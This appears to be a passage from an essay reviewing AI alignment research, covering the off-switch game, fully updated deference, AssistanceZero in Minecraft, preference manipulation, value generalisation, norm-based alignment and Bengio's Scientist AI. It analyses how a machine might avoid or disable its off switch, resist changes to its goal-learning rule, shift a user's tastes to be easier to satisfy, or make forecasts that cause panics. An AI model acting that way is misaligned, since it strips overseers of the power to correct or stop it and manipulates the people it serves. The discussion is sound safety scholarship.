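Adding an off switch doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it, because the faulty machine has no incentive to obey. If the programmers instead force it to shut down whenever she tells it to, she can ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine takes the risky one. This strategy gives her 0.9 on average. But the faulty machine will avoid situations in which she has access to the switch if it can.

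Carey also tried adjusting the machine's reward for shutting down. A large reward makes even a sound machine shut down when it should keep working. A reward that exactly offsets what the machine loses by stopping works only if avoiding shutdown would leave it worse off. The machine will avoid shutdown if it can gain even slightly by doing so, perhaps because the switch contains useful parts.

His objection seems right to me on engineering grounds, because people want an off switch for when everything else has failed.

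An agent's acceptance of shutdown shouldn't depend on the reward formula and every starting probability being correct. One proposed remedy is a small, separate shutdown module with code simple enough to verify. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can meet all of a standard list of requirements for accepting shutdown across a broad class of environments. It proposes several rewards in strict order, with safety ahead of the task. Both remedies require people to fix more in advance.

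### When the machine has learned enough

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the plan only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out Yudkowsky's objection, which develops this possibility.

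Suppose the robot could watch the woman for a week and become certain whether she would like the plan. It would then carry out the plan only if she would like it, which is worth 7 on average, while deferring to her today is worth 6.5 if she errs 5% of the time. The robot therefore prefers to keep the switch out of her reach, watch her for a week and then act. It can foresee this from the start, so its uncertainty today doesn't make it accept a shutdown.

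If the robot's conclusion about a person's goal is correct, she does slightly better than if it had deferred to her. The danger is that her real goal may not be among those the robot considers. The 2022 blog post illustrates this with a machine that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips but doesn't know which colour they prefer. Once it learns the colour, it has no further reason to listen to them.

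Russell replied that a machine could become certain of something so wrong only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. He added that a small error might not matter much. If acting on the machine's conclusion gave people 99.9% of the possible benefit, they would probably still be far better off than on their own. He also pointed out that watching can do harm, for example if the robot is blocking a railway line, and that the robot would then have a reason to ask before continuing.

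Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops learning when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He thinks that with any rule we currently know how to write, the machine's best guess at that point would be far from what people value.

According to the blog post, the main question is whether a machine could form a wrong model of human wants that nothing could correct. The theory of inferred rewards gives Yudkowsky some support. Some ambiguities remain however long a machine watches people, and a small error about how people choose can produce a large error about what they want. A designer can avoid the paperclip case by giving some probability to a very wide range of goals, but that doesn't solve these problems. But those results concern worst cases, and they don't show that a carefully designed machine would come close to one.

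### Building houses with a helper

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in toy settings with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the video game *Minecraft* with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, but only the person can see the plan. Both gain a point for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and both lose a point for each mistake.

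Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for blocks it placed itself helped a little. But they warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by keeping the person from building so it could place the blocks itself.

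The paper's own method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from choosing what to do. A network predicts which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search like the one in AlphaZero then uses these predictions to plan. The table shows results with a simulated person and houses the assistants hadn't seen in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
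|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The researchers also had to decide how to simulate a person. Simulated people who only maximised reward built much faster than real people and predicted their actions badly. Those who only copied recorded players predicted actions well but built too slowly, apparently because small errors accumulated. The most useful ones combined copying with planning and needed recordings of only 18 sessions with five players.

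Real players then built a house under four conditions. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When a player broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero could work out the mistake and break the other wrong blocks.

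This is good evidence that a machine can help with a goal nobody has told it. It is weaker evidence against imitation, because the imitator learned from only a few sessions with the expert. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained on human ratings, because that method was hard to apply to the game.

During training, AssistanceZero could score each of its guesses against the correct plan of the house. A program learning people's values couldn't do this, because nobody has a record of the correct answers about what people want. To train chat assistants this way, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using written task descriptions as the hidden goals and a second language model to judge whether the assistant has completed them. That judge would then be part of what the assistant's designers had fixed.

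### What "fixed" means here

AssistanceZero pursued a different goal in every house, but the formula for the reward never changed. The 2022 blog post compares this kind of arrangement to telling a machine to do whatever is written in a sealed letter. The machine revises its idea of what to do as it learns about the letter, but the instruction stays the same.

The standard assistance game still expresses the objective as a single number, and the objective stays fixed because the person's goal doesn't change during the game. The game relaxes only the requirement to specify the objective in advance. Designers don't have to specify the person's goal, but they still specify which goals are possible, how likely each one is, and how people act on them.

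The machine takes these specifications as fixed, but its makers may be able to correct them in the next version. A wrong rule for learning goals is then much less serious than if they had only one chance. But they can correct it only if the current version lets them replace it. Yudkowsky argues that by default a machine would resist a change to its rule for learning goals, just as a machine built to make paperclips would resist an order to make staples.

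### Wants that change

People's wants change, and a machine may cause the change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll and colleagues model a person as having a set of possible reward functions. The machine's actions can move her from one to another, so the same event may score well under one function and badly under another.

Suppose a woman gets 6 points from a month of reading novels and would get 3 from a month of watching short videos. A month of videos would change her tastes, and she would then get 9 points a month from videos and only 1 from novels. The table gives the totals for a year.

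| Plan | By her original tastes | By her tastes at the time | By the tastes videos give her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 72 | 72 | 12 |
| Short videos | 36 | 102 | 108 |

A machine that tries to satisfy whatever she wants at the time will choose the videos, and so make her easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues show that existing alignment methods can systematically encourage this kind of questionable influence.

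Judging by her original tastes would protect the novels, but it would also count against changes she might be glad of, such as coming to love the violin. The machine could ask her in advance which changes she would welcome, but she may not know, and her answer might change later. Watching her can't settle whether her earlier or later self should have the final say, so somebody has to decide.

### One task or a whole life

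Working out which house a player wants is narrow value learning, in which a machine learns the goal of a particular task. Ambitious value learning would mean learning all of a person's values well enough to act on them in any situation. Yudkowsky's objection matters most for the ambitious kind, because a helper that misunderstands how high the player wants a wall does little harm before the player corrects it.

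Narrow learning can teach a machine the goal of one task without teaching it anything else the person cares about. A household robot might learn exactly where a man wants a shelf and drill through a water pipe to put it there. The designer could teach it about pipes, but only if she anticipated the risk.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) calls the step from known values to unknown ones the value generalisation problem. It proposes that a machine should infer some of a person's values from her other values, as well as from her behaviour. Suppose a woman has given up meat because she cares about animals. A machine might conclude that she would rather not own a fur coat, although nobody has seen her choose a coat. A list of scores for outcomes wouldn't contain the connection between her concern for animals and her view of the coat.

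This proposal could greatly reduce how much a machine has to observe, to the extent that people's values have the rational structure it assumes. But many people who avoid meat for the animals' sake still wear leather shoes, and the machine would need some way to tell whether such a person has made an exception or just hasn't thought about it.

### Norms instead of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether preferences are the right thing to learn. They argue against aligning one powerful system with humanity's combined preferences. Instead, they want people to agree on norms for each of many systems, based on its purpose.

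Tutoring shows the difference between learning a person's preferences and following the norms of a role. Late at night, a pupil may strongly prefer a tutor who writes his essay for him, but under the usual norms for tutors, a good one refuses. A machine that learned only the pupil's preferences would write the essay, unless it could infer that on reflection he would rather learn something. A machine that followed the norms for tutors would refuse without having to work out what he would want on reflection.

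Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also criticise the common practice of pooling many people's ratings. Someone may prefer one answer to another because it is more accurate, because it is politer, or because she likes it better overall, and the pooled score mixes these judgements. It also hides people's disagreements about values.

Learning norms still requires fixing some things in advance, such as who takes part in the agreement and what happens if they can't agree. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) develops the idea for machines that don't have time to work out from scratch what everyone affected would accept, and proposes quicker approximations suited to the situation. However, it assumes that the purpose of an agreement is "mutual benefit", measured by people's preferences or welfare. Preferences are therefore still used to judge the norms, although each machine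 no longer has to estimate them in every conversation.

### Predictors without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a third answer, a machine with no goals of its own, which they call Scientist AI. It would explain and predict without acting in the world, and one use would be helping researchers build more capable systems safely.

Sutton complained that imitation gives a machine no real goal. Bengio and colleagues worry about nearly the opposite, that a machine which imitates people may pick up goals nobody intended. For example, people generally want to stay alive, and their writing reflects this. A machine that copied them closely enough might resist being switched off, even if no engineer had rewarded it for surviving. This seems plausible given how language models learn to play characters, though it leaves open how strongly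 a copied goal would guide a machine's behavior.

Scientist AI would still have a fixed training criterion, and Bengio and colleagues want that criterion to be independent of the machine's interactions with the real world, because a forecast can make itself come true. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the machine publishes that figure, but publishing a forecast of 99% would start a panic and raise that chance to 99%. Both forecasts would be accurate, but under the logarithmic loss, the 5% forecast has an average loss of about 0.20 and the 99% forecast has a loss of about 0.06. A machine trained on the results of its published forecasts would therefore learn to cause panics. Bengio and colleagues suggest restricting the machine to hypothetical questions, such as what would happen to the bank if nobody ever saw the forecast.

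A predictor like this could help with value learning. Someone could ask which route the woman would take if she knew how long each one was, and the machine could predict her choice without having a goal about it. But the person asking has chosen to count her informed choice as what she wants. Dewey's designer would have written that decision about evidence into a rule.

Someone could also build an agent around the predictor. A short program could query it for the action most likely to lead to some outcome, take that action and repeat. The combined system would pursue whatever outcome the programmer had specified, even though the predictor itself had no goal.
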